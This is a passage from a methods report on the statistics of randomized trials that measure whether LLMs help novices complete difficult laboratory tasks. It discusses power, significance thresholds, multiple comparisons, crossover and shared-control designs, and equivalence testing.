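A trial can detect a smaller relative gain on a task that more people can finish. On cell culture, where 55% of the Internet arm succeeded, the trial could have detected a rise to 76%. That is a larger gain in percentage points (21 against 15) but a much smaller ratio (1.4 against 3.3). The trial would have needed about 200 people per arm to detect the difference of almost 14 points observed on this task.

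Power describes which effects a trial is likely to detect, but once the data are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to which effects remain plausible. For the core tasks, the 95% interval (−9.9 to 6.9 points) makes a gain of 15 points implausible, even though the trial would have had a one-in-five chance of missing a gain that large. The interval does not rule out a gain of 6 points, which would nearly double the number of novices who finish. The interval for the ratio of success rates is even wider, from 0.24 to 2.62.

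The trial's p-value of 0.759 comes from a one-sided test for improvement, which could not have found a significant harmful effect, however badly the LLM arm had done. A two-sided test would have allowed for the possibility that bad advice makes novices less successful.

### The dispute over thresholds

Researchers disagree about how much evidence an uplift study should require. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% significance threshold but want at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. They argue that missing a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm.

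*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a 0.5% significance threshold for new causal claims. The reasons it gives are that early studies set precedents in a young field, researchers have many choices about how to analyse their data, and the results may influence deployment. It allows looser thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

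| Standard | Case A, gain of 35 points (people per arm) | Case B, gain of 10 points (people per arm) | Case A, interaction of 15 points (people per cell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold, 80% power | 28 | 385 | 254 |
| 5% threshold, 95% power | 46 | 637 | 421 |
| 0.5% threshold, 80% power | 47 | 653 | 431 |
| 0.5% threshold, 95% power | 70 | 972 | 641 |

Either change adds about two-thirds to the sample, but they reduce different errors. Suppose researchers test 100 models, ten of which add 10 points while the rest add nothing. With the usual standard, they would expect to find eight of the ten and raise four or five false alarms. With 95% power, they would expect to miss only one dangerous model in every two such sets of 100, but would raise just as many false alarms. With the 0.5% threshold and 80% power, they would still expect to miss two of the ten, but would raise only about one false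 alarm in every two sets.

When the sample can't grow, reducing the risk of a false positive increases the risk of a false negative, and vice versa. If researchers kept 385 people per arm in Case B and adopted the 0.5% threshold, power would fall from 80% to 50%. To reach 95% power with the same number of people, they would have to accept a threshold of about 25%.

For a release decision, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument when a false alarm leads only to a delay and a second trial. Their argument is weaker if one positive result would permanently withhold a useful model. The 0.5% threshold is better suited to a general claim that AI gives novices a new ability, because other people may rely on that claim for years. A developer could take precautions after a result at the 5% level and still describe the evidence as preliminary. This is compatible with the guidelines, under which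 researchers should treat p-values as degrees of evidence instead of a pass or fail.

Power also depends on the smallest effect the researchers decide they must not miss. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example. If 5% of people succeed without the model, a trial needs 77 people per arm for a 95% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. But a fivefold rise is impossible if more than 20% already succeed. When the control group has a strong toolkit, researchers should therefore set the smallest effect of concern in percentage points.

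### Several arms and several tests

Extra arms increase the risk of a false positive, just as testing many steps of a task does. With four useless models, the chance of at least one false positive is 19% if the comparisons are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so the threshold for each model would fall from 5% to 1.25%. In Case B, this raises the number of people needed per arm from 385 to 547.

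Vaccaro and colleagues prefer lenient corrections because strict ones can hide real dangers. They ask researchers to report p-values with and without correction, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. Active Site did not correct its secondary outcomes, reasoning that each task measured a different laboratory skill. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* also omits the correction, partly because it used a single pooled test for its main hypothesis and treated its comparisons of individual models as exploratory.

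Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. If a developer will make a separate decision about each of four models, testing the other three doesn't weaken the evidence about any one of them. If a researcher instead highlights whichever model or task produced the lowest p-value, they need to correct for the search, because it makes a striking result more likely.

### Ways to need fewer people

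Several designs can reduce the number of participants. In these examples, the tested model raises success from 50% to 60%, as in Case B.

| Method | People without it | People with it |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover, with a correlation of 0.5 between each person's results | 770 | 193 |
| Graded score instead of pass or fail | 770 | About 490 |
| Adjustment for pre-trial information, worth 50% more participants | 770 | About 513 |
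| One larger control group for four models | 3,080 in four separate trials | 1,722 |
| Dropping two of four models after 50 people per arm | 1,925 | 1,255 |

In a crossover design, each person does one task with the model and a similar task without it, in random order, so differences in skill largely cancel out. The total number of people needed is roughly n × (1 − r), where n is the size of one arm in an ordinary trial and r is the correlation between a person's two results. Needing fewer people helps most when the participants are experts, who are scarce and vary widely in experience.

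However, people may carry over what they learned from the model. Suppose those who use it first then succeed 56% of the time without it, instead of 50%. Half of the participants have the model first, so the average success rate without it rises to 53%, and the measured gain falls from 10 points to 7. A break between tasks, which drug trials use to let the first drug leave the body, doesn't remove knowledge. Researchers can avoid carry-over by comparing only the first tasks, but then they lose most of the saving. If everyone uses the model second, the measured gain also includes the effects of practice and extra time, as it did for the Amazon study's crossover group.

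Scoring participants' work on a scale can reduce the number needed, because recording only who passed discards information. If scores follow a bell curve and the model raises everyone's score by the same amount, a trial that uses the scores needs about 36% fewer people than a pass/fail trial when the pass mark is near the middle, and about 75% fewer when only 6.6% pass. But a model could improve mediocre work without helping anyone finish, and researchers would then find an effect on scores that has little bearing on the danger.

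Giving partial credit for each stage can preserve information when few participants finish the task. Several researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended measuring sub-tasks for this reason. The stages need to be spread across the task. Active Site's milestones came fairly late, so they did little to distinguish participants who made a good start from those who barely began. Researchers should also check that the stages matter for the outcome. If every stage earns one point, a model that helps people order materials can raise the average score even if nobody gets past the hardest laboratory step.

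Adjusting for information collected before the trial removes some of the variation between participants. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses an LLM to predict each participant's outcome from this information, including text, and then adjusts the estimated effect. In one setting, this improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more participants would have. An uplift study might gain less, because it can be hard to predict who will succeed at an unfamiliar task.

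Replacing people with simulated participants could save more, but it doesn't measure the same thing. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) argues that LLMs can generate extra responses at almost no cost and so increase statistical power. But if simulated novices make different mistakes from real ones, adding thousands of them would only make a wrong estimate look precise.

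Researchers who test several models at the same time can compare them all with one shared control group instead of recruiting a separate one for each model. The most efficient size for the shared group is the size of one treatment arm times the square root of the number of treatment arms, so with four models it should be twice as large as each arm. In the example, each treatment arm has 287 people and the control group has 574. But an unusually weak control group would make all four models look more helpful than they are.

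Dropping arms early reduces the number of participants needed if they join over time. It would not have helped Active Site, which assigned all 153 participants at once. Dropping arms early also risks discarding a dangerous model. If a model raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, there is about an 18% chance that its arm will be doing no better than the control group after 50 people in each. Researchers should fix the rule for dropping arms in advance and account for repeated looks at the data. If they test at the 5% significance level after each additional 20% of participants and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%.

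### Testing for a negligible effect

An equivalence test usually needs more people, but it allows researchers to show that an effect is small. They choose a margin they consider too small to matter, then run two one-sided tests to check that the effect is below the upper limit and above the lower one. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing whenever a result is not significant, because failing to find a difference does not show that the difference is negligible.

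If half of the people in each arm succeed and the model adds nothing, researchers need 429 people per arm for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within 10 percentage points of zero, using a 5% level for each of the two one-sided tests. For a margin of 5 points, they need 1,713 per arm. If they only want to show that the model adds less than 5 points, without ruling out that it lowers the success rate, they need just one of the tests and 1,237 people per arm.

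For Active Site's core tasks, the whole 95% confidence interval lies within 10 percentage points of zero, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a 10-point margin but fail one with a 5-point margin. A 10-point margin is generous for such a difficult task, since a rise from 6.6% to 16.6% would mean two and a half times as many successful novices.
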